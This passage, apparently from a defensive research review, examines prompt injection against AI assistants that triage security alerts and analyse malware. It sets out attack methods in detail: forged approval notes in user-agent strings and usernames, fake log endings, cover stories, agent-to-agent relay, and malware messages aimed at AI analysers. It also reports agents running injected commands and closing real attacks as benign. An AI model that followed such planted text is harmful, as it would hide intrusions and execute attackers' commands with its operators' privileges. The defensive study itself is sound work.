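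Shah also ran four guardrail classifiers alongside the agents, recording their results but not letting them block anything. Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected one of the 32 attacks and Google's Model Armor detected none. ProtectAI's open-source classifier detected one but also raised a false alarm on a control. Amazon's tool doesn't inspect what other tools return. The classifiers did detect the same attacks when given them without the surrounding log format, so Shah argues that timestamps, service names and error codes make an injection look like routine operations. Google told him that its reward programme doesn't cover ways around its safety guardrails.

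These results are probably close to a worst case for an agent that can take actions. Shah's tools accepted any command, while a real product may offer narrower ones, and he didn't test any production agents. He wrote all the attacks himself and identified dangerous commands with a list of text patterns that he hadn't validated. The models he tested date from April 2026 or earlier, so the results don't show how Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would perform.

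The confidence intervals are also narrower than they should be. Shah gives an upper limit of 2.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6's true rate, based on zero successes in 160 trials. But those trials were five repeats of 32 texts, and repeats of the same text tend to turn out alike. Counting each text once gives an upper limit of

1 − 0.025^(1/32) ≈ 11%.

The true limit lies somewhere between the two. Either way, the gap between Sonnet and Llama is far too large to be chance.

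Debugging also differs from triage because a debugging agent has to find a repair and carry it out. When Devstral ran an injected command, its stated justification was that the log documented the solution. Triage gives an assistant less reason to look for commands in a log, but the assistant does look for reasons to close an alert.

### Agentjacking and Ghostjacking

Tenet Security, a startup that sells protection against rogue AI agents, has demonstrated similar attacks on widely used products. In June 2026 it described Agentjacking, an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website that uses Sentry includes a public key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report.

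The attacker writes a report that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. A developer later asks a coding agent to deal with unresolved errors, and the agent retrieves the false report and runs the command in it with the developer's privileges. Sentry's connector only supplies the report. The agent runs the command through its separate command-line access, so the danger comes from combining two tools that each work as intended.

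Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* claims that 2,388 organisations were exposed and that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled tests. These are the vendor's own test results, and it profits if companies worry about such attacks. A SOC also can't work out from a count of successful attacks how often one would succeed against its own agent. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran the code even when told to ignore it, which is consistent with Llama's behaviour under Shah's passive prompt.

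Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet contacted Sentry on 3 June and that Sentry, by Tenet's account, only added a filter for the specific text used in the demonstration. An attacker could get past such a filter by rewording the report. Tenet says a broader fix on Sentry's side is difficult because the underlying problem is that agents treat a tool's output as instructions. It's hard to see how Sentry could solve this alone, since its product exists to pass on text from other people's software.

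Ghostjacking, the August demonstration at DEF CON, was also Tenet's work. It extends the attack to security logs and closely resembles the payroll example. According to SC Media, in the Cloudflare version the attacker puts an injection, disguised as security scanner data, in the user agent of a request that the firewall will block and log. When somebody asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests and fix any problems, the agent reads the attacker's text as a finding.

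Tenet says the agent could then gain further privileges, reach the company's cloud systems, send data to the attacker and leave a backdoor in its own configuration (The Hacker News, 2026). Sending the data out relied on a flaw in Claude Desktop that Anthropic has since fixed. The fix blocks one way of sending data out, but the agent would still read the planted text. A read-only design therefore also has to protect the agent's settings and saved memory, or a single hijacked session could affect every later one.

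Ghostjacking also shows how restrictions on individual agents can fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes how one AI's output can carry the attack to another AI that accepts it. Suppose a SOC gives its triage assistant no power to act, and a second agent, which never reads raw logs, edits the firewall on the assistant's advice. Each agent seems safe on its own, but together they let an outsider change the firewall through a forged note in a user-agent string, because the assistant can turn the note into a recommendation that looks internal.

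The SOC has to apply its limits to the whole chain, much as Peters-Gill and colleagues had to keep untrusted values separate as they passed between agents. Under the Rule of Two, the second agent should treat the assistant's recommendation as untrustworthy input, because an attacker may have influenced it. A human would have to approve the firewall change, even though the agent making it has never read a log.

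### Closing an alert is also a power

Removing the tools for making changes would stop the worst outcomes in LogJack and Ghostjacking. It does much less for triage, where the attacker may only want the label "benign", which has to be in A. No restriction on tools prevents injected text from producing a false label, though how often it can do so is a separate question.

Antipov would let an AI investigate by itself within preset limits, but would restrict its power to close investigations as strictly as its power to block systems or lock out employees. He also thinks closing one alert shouldn't end the investigation, because the AI may be right that the alert is false while related events still need attention.

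Vendors are moving in the opposite direction. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026) describes customer trials in which Stellar Cyber's product processed 138,475 alerts over 124 days. It closed 64% of them (about 88,600) as false positives and escalated 15%. The company presents it as an advantage that the product deals with alerts it classifies as false positives with high confidence before a human opens them.

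The 99.7% agreement with human analysts is less reassuring than it sounds. The remaining 0.3% is about 415 alerts, and a SOC would need to know how many of those were attacks that the product had closed. If the analysts saw the product's verdict before giving their own, that may also have raised the agreement rate.

A second AI is an incomplete substitute for human review. Tsegai and colleagues found that 26 of 225 attacks got past all five of the common approaches they tested, even though nobody had tried to mislead the systems. Comparing the five systems' verdicts would not have revealed these attacks, because the verdicts all agreed. Tsegai and colleagues' own, stricter system escalated 23 of the 26. It is therefore a much better check on mistakes that no attacker caused, but an attacker can write text to mislead a second model too.

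The defence therefore depends on people, and practitioners seem to recognise the risk in this. Participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC staff, ranked overreliance on AI as a bigger concern than AI inventing false information. Most insisted on keeping a human involved, but many were willing to adopt these assistants, citing competitive pressure.

### Analysts and the false "benign"

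Antipov's article opens with the claim that analysts who received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts working without it. The likely source is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which reports a trial of Microsoft's agent. Bono works at Microsoft, so the company was testing its own product.

The trial randomly assigned 167 outside security analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group received their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the informed group received the emails that the AI had labelled malicious first, and could see the AI's verdict and reasons for every email. The other 59 received the emails in the same order as the informed group but didn't know that an AI was involved.

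Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. He changed the AI's verdict on real attacks to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation. Each analyst's set included one such attack and one harmless email falsely labelled malicious.

| What the AI had decided | Informed group | Control group |
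|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious": analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly "not malicious": analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly "malicious": analyst made the same error | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly "not malicious": analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The "three times" claim comes from the last row, although the ratio is closer to 2.7. Each analyst saw one such email, so the row's figures correspond to about 26 of 56 people in the informed group and 9 of 52 in the control group. The difference of 29 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.001). The analysts could open a folder containing the email's text, links and a screenshot, so they had the evidence they needed to overrule the AI.

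They had some reason to trust the AI. Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct, which matched the emails they received, where 19 of 20 were right. Trusting the AI also cut their false alarms on harmless emails from 35% to 14%. An analyst who follows a tool with a good record will usually do better, but an attacker who can inject text chooses when the tool is wrong, and its past accuracy is then a poor guide.

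Analysts seem to be more careful with malicious verdicts. The informed group was not significantly more likely than the control group to accept a false one, and spent about 50% more time on malicious emails. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) found similar behavior in a working SOC, where analysts directly contradicted the assistant on seven tickets. Each time, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. In one case, the assistant misread a link that the alert included only as background on a known piece of malware. The study's conclusion that analysts remained vigilant is fair, but all seven disagreements were about false alarms, so they don't show that analysts would catch a false "benign".

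Practitioners' stated preferences may make this worse. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), SANS instructor Matt Bromiley says practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm a real attack. If SOCs assign human checks to match these preferences, they will check verdicts that an attack is real, which analysts already question, and leave benign verdicts unchecked.

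The trial is limited because it tested phishing emails, not SIEM alerts, and 44 of the 167 analysts had less than a year's experience. The table also compares the informed group with a control group that saw its emails in a different order. People may have paid less attention after a run of harmless emails, whatever the AI's verdicts. Comparing the informed group with the 59 who had the same order but no verdicts would have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report that comparison for the missed attacks. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) offers some support, describing another study in which people using a language model did better on routine security tasks but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones.

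### Whether anyone should review benign verdicts

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review benign verdicts at all. He argues that because analysts mostly agree with the AI, their review adds little protection and takes a lot of time. Microsoft's product already works this way, resolving the emails it classifies as harmless.

His own numbers can be used to test this advice. Let q be the share of attacks that the AI labels benign. The informed analysts caught 88% of attacks labelled malicious and 54% of those labelled benign. If people review only the malicious verdicts, they catch

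0.88 × (1 − q)

of all attacks. If they review everything, they catch

0.88 × (1 − q) + 0.54 × q.

At the trial's built-in error rate of 20%, this gives 70% without the extra review and 81% with it. The extra review means checking 25 emails instead of five, so a SOC with little time might reasonably skip it.

Injection raises q. Pandey and Bhujang's forged claims of authority caused an undefended GPT-4o mini to miss 68% of malicious events. If q were that high, people would catch 28% of attacks by reviewing only malicious verdicts and 65% by reviewing everything. The control group, which had no AI, caught a little over 80%. The 28% and 65% estimates combine two very different experiments and are not a forecast, but they suggest that the case for skipping benign verdicts depends on the AI's errors being rare and accidental.

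### Sampled audits

A SOC that can't review every closed alert can check a random sample. SecurityBrief US describes an analysis that recommends reviewing low-severity closures, feeding missed attacks back into the detection rules and searching for intruders without waiting for an alert. There is little published evidence on how well sampled audits work in practice, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

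Let p be the share of closed alerts that the SOC audits, d the chance that an auditor recognises an attack, and k the number of attacks the assistant has wrongly closed. If the checks are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p × d)^k.

Suppose the SOC audits 5% of its closures. Bono's trial suggests that d is about 0.54 if the auditor sees the AI's verdict and 0.83 if not.

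| Attacks wrongly closed | Auditor sees the verdict | Auditor does not see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 10 | 24% | 35% |
| 50 | 75% | 88% |

A random audit would probably reveal a long campaign but miss a single successful attack. The real chances of detection may be lower, because similar alerts could mislead the same auditor repeatedly. Hiding the verdict from the auditor has no downside and helps in every row of the table. Auditing 5% of the 88,600 alerts closed in the Stellar Cyber trials would have meant opening about 4,400.

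The SOC can do better by choosing which closures to check. It could run the assistant twice, once with all the fields and once with only the structured ones, and audit the alerts whose verdict became less serious when the free text was included. The forged note in the payroll alert would cause that change. Much honest evidence would too, because free text often shows that an alert is false. The SOC would have to measure how many extra reviews this created.

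Software can also check the reason the assistant gives for closing an alert. If the assistant closes the payroll alert and says the activity was approved, the software can look for a matching entry in the company's record of planned changes. A forged note in a user agent can't create such an entry. Antipov warns that many companies don't keep these records properly, in which case neither the software nor a human has anything to compare the claim with.

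### Showing analysts the source field

An analyst's screen could also show which field each of the assistant's claims came from. Beside "the activity was approved", the analyst would see "from the user agent, written by the sender". The forged note would then be much easier to recognise, because nobody records maintenance approvals in the user agent field.

Ordinary code has to attach the label and copy the original text, since a hijacked model could cite the wrong field. The screen should also show the structured fields beside the summary, so that in LevelBlue's example the analyst would see the correct source address next to the false one. If the assistant's claim doesn't match any field, the software can mark it as unsupported. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a case where this would have helped. The assistant named a suspicious subdomain that appeared in neither the alert nor any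 tool's results, and the analyst had to spot the error without a warning.

Analysts need more than access to the source. In Bono's trial, they could open every email, and almost half still missed the attack after the AI had called it harmless. A label beside the claim may work better because it takes less effort to check than a folder of files, but the trial didn't test one. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes an experiment that could settle this, in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure with different combinations of reasoning, source citations and confidence levels. To test injection as well, it would need to include alerts that the assistant had wrongly closed because of an attacker's text.

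## How often hidden instructions change a verdict

With every defence described so far, a SOC loses evidence, completes fewer tasks or uses more of its analysts' time. How much of this it should accept depends on how often an injection would succeed without the defence. Published success rates on security data range from 0% to 96%. Blunt commands to ignore instructions now fail almost every time. False explanations that make an attack look routine often work, though much less often on some models than on others.

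### Forty-eight tests on one small model

The most detailed figures for security logs come from *Poisoning the Watchtower*, which Pandey and Bhujang published in May 2026. They generated artificial log entries in the format of two public intrusion datasets. Each test used 200 entries, including 120 that recorded attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing and scanning. They injected text into one randomly chosen free-text field in each malicious entry, then had GPT-4o mini process the entries.

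The tests used four kinds of hidden text. A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions. A forged authority message claims that an administrator has cleared the event. A forged structure imitates the end of the log and then adds a finished verdict. An obfuscated instruction looks like encoded data.

The assistant had to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. There were four levels of defence: none, field tagging, tagging plus a keyword scrubber, and tagging plus a fixed set of answers. With four kinds of text, this made 48 conditions. The table omits the obfuscated instructions, which failed in all 12 of their conditions.

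| Task | Injected text | No defence | Tagging | Tagging and scrubber | Tagging and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Direct override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classify | Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise | Direct override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summarise | Forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
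| Recommend | Direct override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommend | Forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The figures for classification are suppression rates. For recommendations, an injection counted as successful if the model advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. For summaries, it counted as successful if the model followed the injected instruction, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that the activity was benign.

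The model never labelled a malicious entry benign after a direct override or an obfuscated instruction, so it evidently recognised the malicious activity when nothing misled it. The forged authority therefore accounts for practically all of the 68%. This also means that the malicious activity was easy to recognise, and a model might be easier to sway when the evidence is less clear.

Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier publications. It predicted that, with no defence in place, direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious entries, but the real figure was zero.

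Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with tagging, 13.2% with the scrubber and 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the risk, because they include obfuscated instructions that never worked and direct overrides that rarely did, whereas an attacker would choose whatever works best. Using only the most successful kind of text for each task and defence, the average rates over the three tasks are 68% without a defence, 43% with tagging, 26% with the scrubber and 30% with fixed answers. The scrubber and fixed answers therefore still cut the rate by more than half.

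In classification, forged authority suppressed 15% of malicious entries with tagging alone. Oddly, adding fixed answers raised this to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with few answers to choose from gives more weight to the forged claim. That may be right, but their explanation refers to a choice between two labels, while their description of the defence lists three.

The study has serious limits. It tested one small model from 2024, so its rates say little about what a current leading model would do. Real logs also contain shortened and reformatted fields, which might break an injection or make it harder to notice. The 95% confidence intervals are about 7 to 9 points either side, so the true rate behind the 68% probably lies between 60% and 76%. Even zero successes in 120 entries is compatible with a true rate of up to

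1 − 0.025^(1/120) ≈ 3%.

These intervals account only for chance differences between log entries. Each kind of attack used a few representative texts, and another wording could have worked much better or worse.

### Why summaries fared worst

A classifier makes one decision, and an obvious SQL injection pushes it strongly towards "malicious". Writing a summary involves many smaller decisions about what to include and how certain to sound. Injected text can influence any of them, and the summary may still read like a competent one.

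In one of Pandey and Bhujang's tests, a log entry contained an obvious SQL injection, but its URL also included a forged end to the log and a false verdict. The model reported the entry as routine application traffic. It seems to have treated the forged ending as part of the log's real format, and everything before it as already judged.

Pandey and Bhujang found that forged structure distorted 96% of undefended summaries, but they recorded no explicit benign labels among them. That count may be unreliable, because the one summary they quote from a successful attack says the entry was classified as benign.

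Part of the gap between tasks comes from the scoring, which counts omissions and softened descriptions against a summary. A classifier can't make either mistake. Without a defence, the average attack success rate across the four kinds of text was 38% for summaries and 21% for classification. When the software limited summaries to prepared templates, their average was 16%, compared with 12% for classification. Most of the extra risk in summaries therefore seems to come from letting the model write free text.

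### A much higher rate on production models

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without defences, attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. The paper's benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain injected text. Attacks that split an instruction across several entries, to evade filters that check one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time.

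The 83.4% is an average over the four aims Karanjai and colleagues gave the attacker: hiding activity, causing false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. Only the first corresponds to closing an alert on a real attack, so the suppression rate could be well above or below 83.4%. Hidden instructions may easily make a model add a sentence to its answer but fail to make it label an SQL injection harmless.

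Combining input filters, stricter prompts and output checks cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 8.4%, a much bigger improvement than Pandey and Bhujang's defences achieved. The figure does not cover attackers who adapt their text to these defences.

### Cover stories and newer models

Two studies of newer models both found that direct commands failed while false explanations sometimes succeeded. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that analyse suspected malware. They added text to malicious programs to present each one as part of a legitimate security product, without changing what the program did. They compared the model's verdicts with and without the text.

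The main comparison used 35 Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called malicious. After the change, Gemini called 30 of them benign. Direct overrides in the same programs changed none of its verdicts to benign.

Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 called any of the 35 programs benign after the change, but they rated 25 and 15 of them, respectively, below "malicious", usually as "suspicious". This could help an attacker if the SOC works through its queue in order of severity.

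Those two counts probably overstate the effect. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs by Gemini's original verdicts, so the other models may have rated some of them only suspicious to begin with. In the study, GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine programs suspicious both before and after the change.

The cover story also had to fit the evidence. Security products have good reasons to monitor other programs, so the story suited much of the Windows malware. It suited a set of 40 malicious Linux programs less well, because they mostly resembled botnet software for small devices. Gemini called 16 of the 40 benign. Of the other two models, one rated only one program below "malicious" and the other rated only three.

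Choi and colleagues then warned Gemini in the prompt that the attacker controlled the file's text and that any claims in it needed checking. Gemini still wrongly judged 15 of the 35 Windows programs benign, down from 29 without the warning.

Malware analysis may be harder to protect than triage, because the attacker supplies nearly all the evidence. The payroll alert, by contrast, has eight structured fields that the attacker can't rewrite, but none of them contradicts a claim that the activity was an approved test.

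*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* comes closer to alert triage and includes a late-2026 model. Its author, Jérémy Canale, simulated the logs of a large technology company and had Gemini 4 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite decide which alerts to close. He instructed both models to treat every field as untrusted data.

Fixed injections hardly worked. Texts that ordered the model to call an event benign, or imitated a tool call, made Flash-Lite close one extra attack and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another model write text for the fields an attacker could control and try again after seeing the verdict. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as an approved debugging session or a routine health check.

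| Result | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any injection | 19 | 4 |
| Share of the rest closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share of the rest closed after repeated attempts | 56% within eight | 17% within four |
| The same, with a rule limiting what the model may close | 30% | 8% |

The rule let the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. This rule roughly halved the attacker's success against both models.

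Gemini 4 did much better than Flash-Lite, but its 17% is only four attacks out of 24, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 37%. The later attempts also favoured the attacker more than a real attack would, because the attacking model got feedback from the assistant's verdicts, which an outsider rarely sees. The first-attempt rates don't have this problem because they came before any feedback.

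A test needs a comparison without injected text, because counting every attack closed after an injection would attribute to the attacker's text some mistakes that the assistant makes anyway. In the second row of the table, Gemini 4 wrongly closed four attacks without any injected text, and the injections added four more. In a separate run without injections, Canale let each model filter every alert. Of the 39 attacks that had raised alerts, 12 disappeared completely from the analysts' queue with Gemini 4 and 17 with Flash-Lite.

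There don't seem to be comparable figures for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, whose system cards mainly cover attempts to make an agent misuse its tools.

### Misleading comments and large files

Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network for hosting and protecting websites, tested whether comments in computer code could mislead an AI reviewer. It took 100 malicious or abusive scripts that customers had tried to run on its Workers service, just over half of them for phishing. It added between one and 1,000 comments claiming that the code was safe, and made 18,400 calls to seven unnamed models, four cheaper ones and three leading ones.

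On the most vulnerable of the cheaper models, 20 comments or fewer reduced the detection rate from 90% to 67%. Adding far more comments helped the attacker less. At around 1,000, most of the models treated the repeated claims of safety as a sign of fraud, and one of the cheaper models classified 91% of the scripts as malicious.

An earlier round of the research used only short excerpts from scripts. Heavy use of safety claims increased detection by most of the cheaper models in that round. A comment that looks suspicious in a short excerpt may attract less attention in a full script.

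File size had a larger effect than the comments. Cloudflare found that models detected only 12–18% of malicious scripts larger than 3 MB, whatever comments the scripts contained. Cloudflare attributes this to the harmless library code in these files, which can fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or draw its attention away from the few malicious lines. The largest window in the test held about 2.8 MB of code, so no model received the whole of a file larger than 3 MB, and the malicious part may sometimes have been cut off.

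Cloudflare also found that detection across all the models fell to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file. This figure probably reflects both the comments and file size, because 20 comments make up a smaller share of a large file than of a small one, and models do worse on large files anyway. It is therefore hard to tell whether this proportion is the most effective for an attacker, as Cloudflare presents it. The fall from 90% to 67% is better evidence about comments alone, because it compares versions of the same scripts.

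All 100 scripts were malicious, so the test can't measure false alarms. A model that flagged every script with many comments would score very well. In a SOC, the same behavior could fill the queue with alerts about harmless scripts.

The payroll alert is far too short to overwhelm a model. An agent that searches the SIEM is more exposed, because an attacker could bury the important request among thousands of harmless ones from the same address. Withholding the free text would shorten each search result but not reduce the number of results.

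### Attempts in real attacks

Cloudflare began its research after finding a real attempt to mislead AI reviewers in March 2026. Someone had written a script that used Workers to carry VPN and proxy traffic, and had added thousands of lines of comments in several languages telling AI reviewers that the code was legitimate. That person seems to have overdone it, because in Cloudflare's later tests that sort of repetition was more likely to expose a script than to hide it.

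SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, describes a more sophisticated attempt in *macOS.Gaslight* (2026). Gaslight is a backdoor for Macs that gives its operator remote access and can steal browser data and saved passwords. It contains 38 false system messages about expired credentials, insufficient memory, a full disk and similar failures. The messages imitate the format an AI analysis tool might use for its own prompts, so that the tool appears to be breaking down.

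Gaslight's messages are meant to make the tool give up, refuse or cut its analysis short. A test that counted only benign verdicts would record each of these outcomes as a failed attack, although any of them could delay the discovery of the malware. SentinelLABS doesn't report whether the messages work on any model. It attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea, so interest in these techniques extends beyond hobbyists.

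SentinelLABS also mentions two attacks on software supply chains. The Hades malware opened with a fake injection meant to confuse AI analysis, and leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware contained a string meant to stop Claude Code from examining it. SentinelLABS advises people who build AI analysis tools to treat the contents of a sample as hostile and be ready to withhold hostile content from the model entirely.

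These cases show that attackers are trying hidden instructions, but not how often they work. The cases also involve scripts and malware files, where the attacker has room for thousands of words. A user agent or username holds much less text, and the SIEM may shorten it further.

For his DEF CON 34 poster, Seymour tested which attacker-controlled fields reach a production SIEM and whether text in those fields then steers the agents that read it. The published abstract gives no success rates and doesn't identify the fields, so the best public figures still come from artificial logs.

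### Why the rates differ

The table compares the main results before any added defence. Canale's prompt already included an instruction to distrust the fields, so his figures would count as partly defended in the other studies.

| Study | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pandey and Bhujang, classification | The model labels a malicious entry benign | 0% to 68%, depending on the text |
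| Pandey and Bhujang, summaries | The summary omits, softens or denies the attack | 0% to 96%, depending on the text |
| Karanjai and colleagues | The attacker achieves one of four aims | 83.4% on average |
| Choi and colleagues, strict measure | The model calls a malicious Windows program benign | 0% to 86%, depending on the model |
| Choi and colleagues, broad measure | The model rates the program below "malicious" | 43% to 89%, depending on the model |
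| Canale, first attempt | The model closes an attack that it would otherwise have kept | 17% and 22% |

How often hidden instructions succeed depends heavily on the model, so a SOC can't apply a rate measured on one model to another. Choi and colleagues' cover story got most of the Windows programs past Gemini 2.5 Pro and none past the other two models on the strict measure. In Shah's tests, debugging agents issued the planted command in 0% to 86.2% of trials, depending on the model.

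The mix of attacks also affects the success rate. The Emerging Evaluations Project recorded successful attacks in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%) with five open models. That rate includes runs in which the search step never fetched the planted log line, so it may partly reflect how well the search worked.

The results in *Poisoning the Watchtower* show how a test could make a model look safer than it is. A SOC that tried only direct overrides on GPT-4o mini would have measured a suppression rate of zero, but one forged approval could still have closed its alerts. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes a test that placed injections in failed-login records, and eight of those injections were direct overrides. Some of the test's alerts also included a field named "llm_injection_payload". If the model received that name, it would have marked where the attack was.

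An attacker's knowledge can change the success rate even when the model and task stay the same. Eight attempts with feedback raised the success rate against Flash-Lite from 22% to 56%. Most of the other studies used fixed texts, which is realistic for a criminal who sends the same request to thousands of companies but underestimates the success rate of an attacker who has practised on the same product.

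All of these measures count individual verdicts, but an intruder usually sets off several alerts. Suppose an attack raises n alerts and injected text closes each one with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of closing them all is

pⁿ.

With three alerts, the chance is about 31% when p is 0.68 and 0.5% when p is 0.17. The true chance is probably higher, since a text that fools an assistant once is likely to fool it again. But some alerts may contain nothing the attacker wrote, and those would remain open.

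Canale's complete system sent the riskiest alerts directly to analysts and connected evidence about the same people and machines, so one attack tended to raise several alerts. In seven attacks that depended on Gemini 4's verdict, his adaptive attacker got the targeted alert closed twice, but both times another alert from the same attack that the attacker couldn't reach stayed in the queue. Seven attacks are too few to establish that the design works, but the result suggests that a SOC should measure how many whole attacks disappear as well as how many alerts.

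### Removing the free text altogether

None of these studies appears to have run the assistant on the same alerts with the free text removed. Pandey and Bhujang's scrubber deletes only listed phrases. Cloudflare and Choi et al. compared files with and without the added text, but both versions contained the attacker's code.

The missing figure is how many attacks the assistant would close because it lacked the evidence in the text. Let w be that share. Let b be the share of attacks that the assistant closes when it reads ordinary free text, i the share that it closes when the text contains an injection, and π the share of attacks that carry one. Withholding then loses fewer attacks if

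w < (1 − π) × b + π × i.

For Pandey and Bhujang's undefended classifier, b was about 0 and i was 0.68 for forged authority. If one attack in a hundred carried text forging authority, withholding would be better only if it caused the assistant to close less than 0.7% of attacks. If half of them did, the limit would be 34%. With tagging, i falls to 0.15 and the two limits fall to 0.15% and 7.5%.

Few attacks on SIEM alerts currently seem to carry injections, which is a reason to let the assistant read the text. But π depends on what attackers expect to work, so it would rise if they learned that many SOCs relied on an assistant's verdict to close alerts. π also differs between attackers, so a SOC that mainly worries about a capable intruder who has studied its assistant should assume π is close to 1 for that intruder's attacks, however rare injections are in the rest of its queue.

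## Whether structured fields are free of attackers' text

The comparison between withholding free text and giving the model full access assumes that withholding blocks every injection. This is true only if the fields the model still reads contain nothing an attacker wrote. Some alert fields that look safe, because they have short technical names and usually hold short technical values, can also hold an attacker's text. For example, a "username" field will hold a whole paragraph if somebody types one into the login box and no software rejects it.

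### Web, SSH and Windows logs

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (September 2025) describes tests of this on three kinds of log by Tom Neaves, a consultant in the company's SpiderLabs team. Each time, an assistant with a brief standing instruction to help security analysts fetched the log from a database and summarised it. Neaves used a different model for each log and doesn't name the models.

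Neaves first added an instruction to the user agent of an ordinary page request to a web server. The instruction was to report a false source address without mentioning the change, and the model complied. Its summary described the user agent as a normal browser and left out the added text, so an analyst would have had no reason to open the log. The instruction also worked when he put it in the URL.

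The second log came from SSH, a service for remote login. Neaves tried to log in with a username that began with "root", the standard administrator account, and continued with a similar instruction. The login failed, but the server logged the whole username. The model reported a failed login by root from the false address.

Neaves got an instruction into Windows logs, which had looked harder to exploit because the documentation he found limited usernames to 20 characters. Windows records the username and domain from each failed login. When he tried a 30-character username, all 30 characters appeared in the log. He then put 120 characters in each field, and Windows kept all 240. He didn't look for the real limit, because this was already more than he needed. His instruction took up roughly 110 characters of the username and 75 of the domain. The model's summary named the wrong workstation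 and source address, stated that no domain had been specified, and advised the analyst to investigate the false address.

The 20-character limit presumably applies to existing accounts. A failed login doesn't need a real account, so Windows logs whatever the other machine sent.

Neaves held back the Windows details until January 2026 while he was in contact with Microsoft. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft decided that the issue didn't meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The decision is defensible because a security log that cut long usernames short would lose evidence, but it leaves the SOC to check the fields itself.

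Neaves shows one output per case and gives no success rates, so his demonstrations don't establish how often a current model would follow injected instructions. His finding that the Windows log kept 240 characters of a stranger's text doesn't depend on the model, though. A SIEM might still shorten the fields on arrival, but he didn't test this.

At least one widely used product preserves attackers' text. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Cloudflare's firewall logged Tenet's blocked requests word for word, and that Tenet claims its attack through this log worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If a field is short, an attacker can split the text across several entries, as in some of the attacks that Karanjai and colleagues tested.

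### A column's name and type

A log schema is an agreed list of field names and types, which lets a SIEM store records from many products in the same columns. Elastic publishes one called the Elastic Common Schema (ECS). Some of the fields listed in Elastic's *ECS fields* have types that can't hold a sentence. An IP address has the type "ip", a port is a whole number, a timestamp is a date, and the field that records whether a program's signature is valid is true or false.

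Most of the other fields have the type "keyword", which is a string of characters. The schema gives this type both to two-letter country codes, which have about 250 legitimate values, and to login names, which have no fixed set. Hostnames, email addresses and the name of a program's signer are also keywords.

Elastic also stores a process's command line as a string, including the path to the program. Whoever creates a file chooses its name and folder, so an intruder who can run a program on a company laptop can put their own text in the file path and the process name.

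Domain lookups have the same problem, because malware can request any name. Elastic's *DNS fields* requires software to replace line breaks and unprintable characters in the name with codes. This stops the name from disrupting the log's layout but leaves ordinary words readable.

Similar field names can also mislead an engineer who is writing an allowlist. The schema's client.ip field must hold an IP address, but client.address is a keyword field. Some logs put a domain name where the address should be, so Elastic says to store the raw value in client.address and then copy it to the appropriate field. An engineer who allows client.address on the assumption that it holds only IP addresses therefore lets in free text.

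A schema may list a field's allowed values without enforcing them. Elastic's *Using the Categorization Fields* gives allowed values for an event's outcome and states that others "should not be used", but the field's type is keyword, which accepts any string. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's schema for its own alert software, the outcome must be "failure", "success" or "unknown", but the reason for the event and the full URL are still plain strings.

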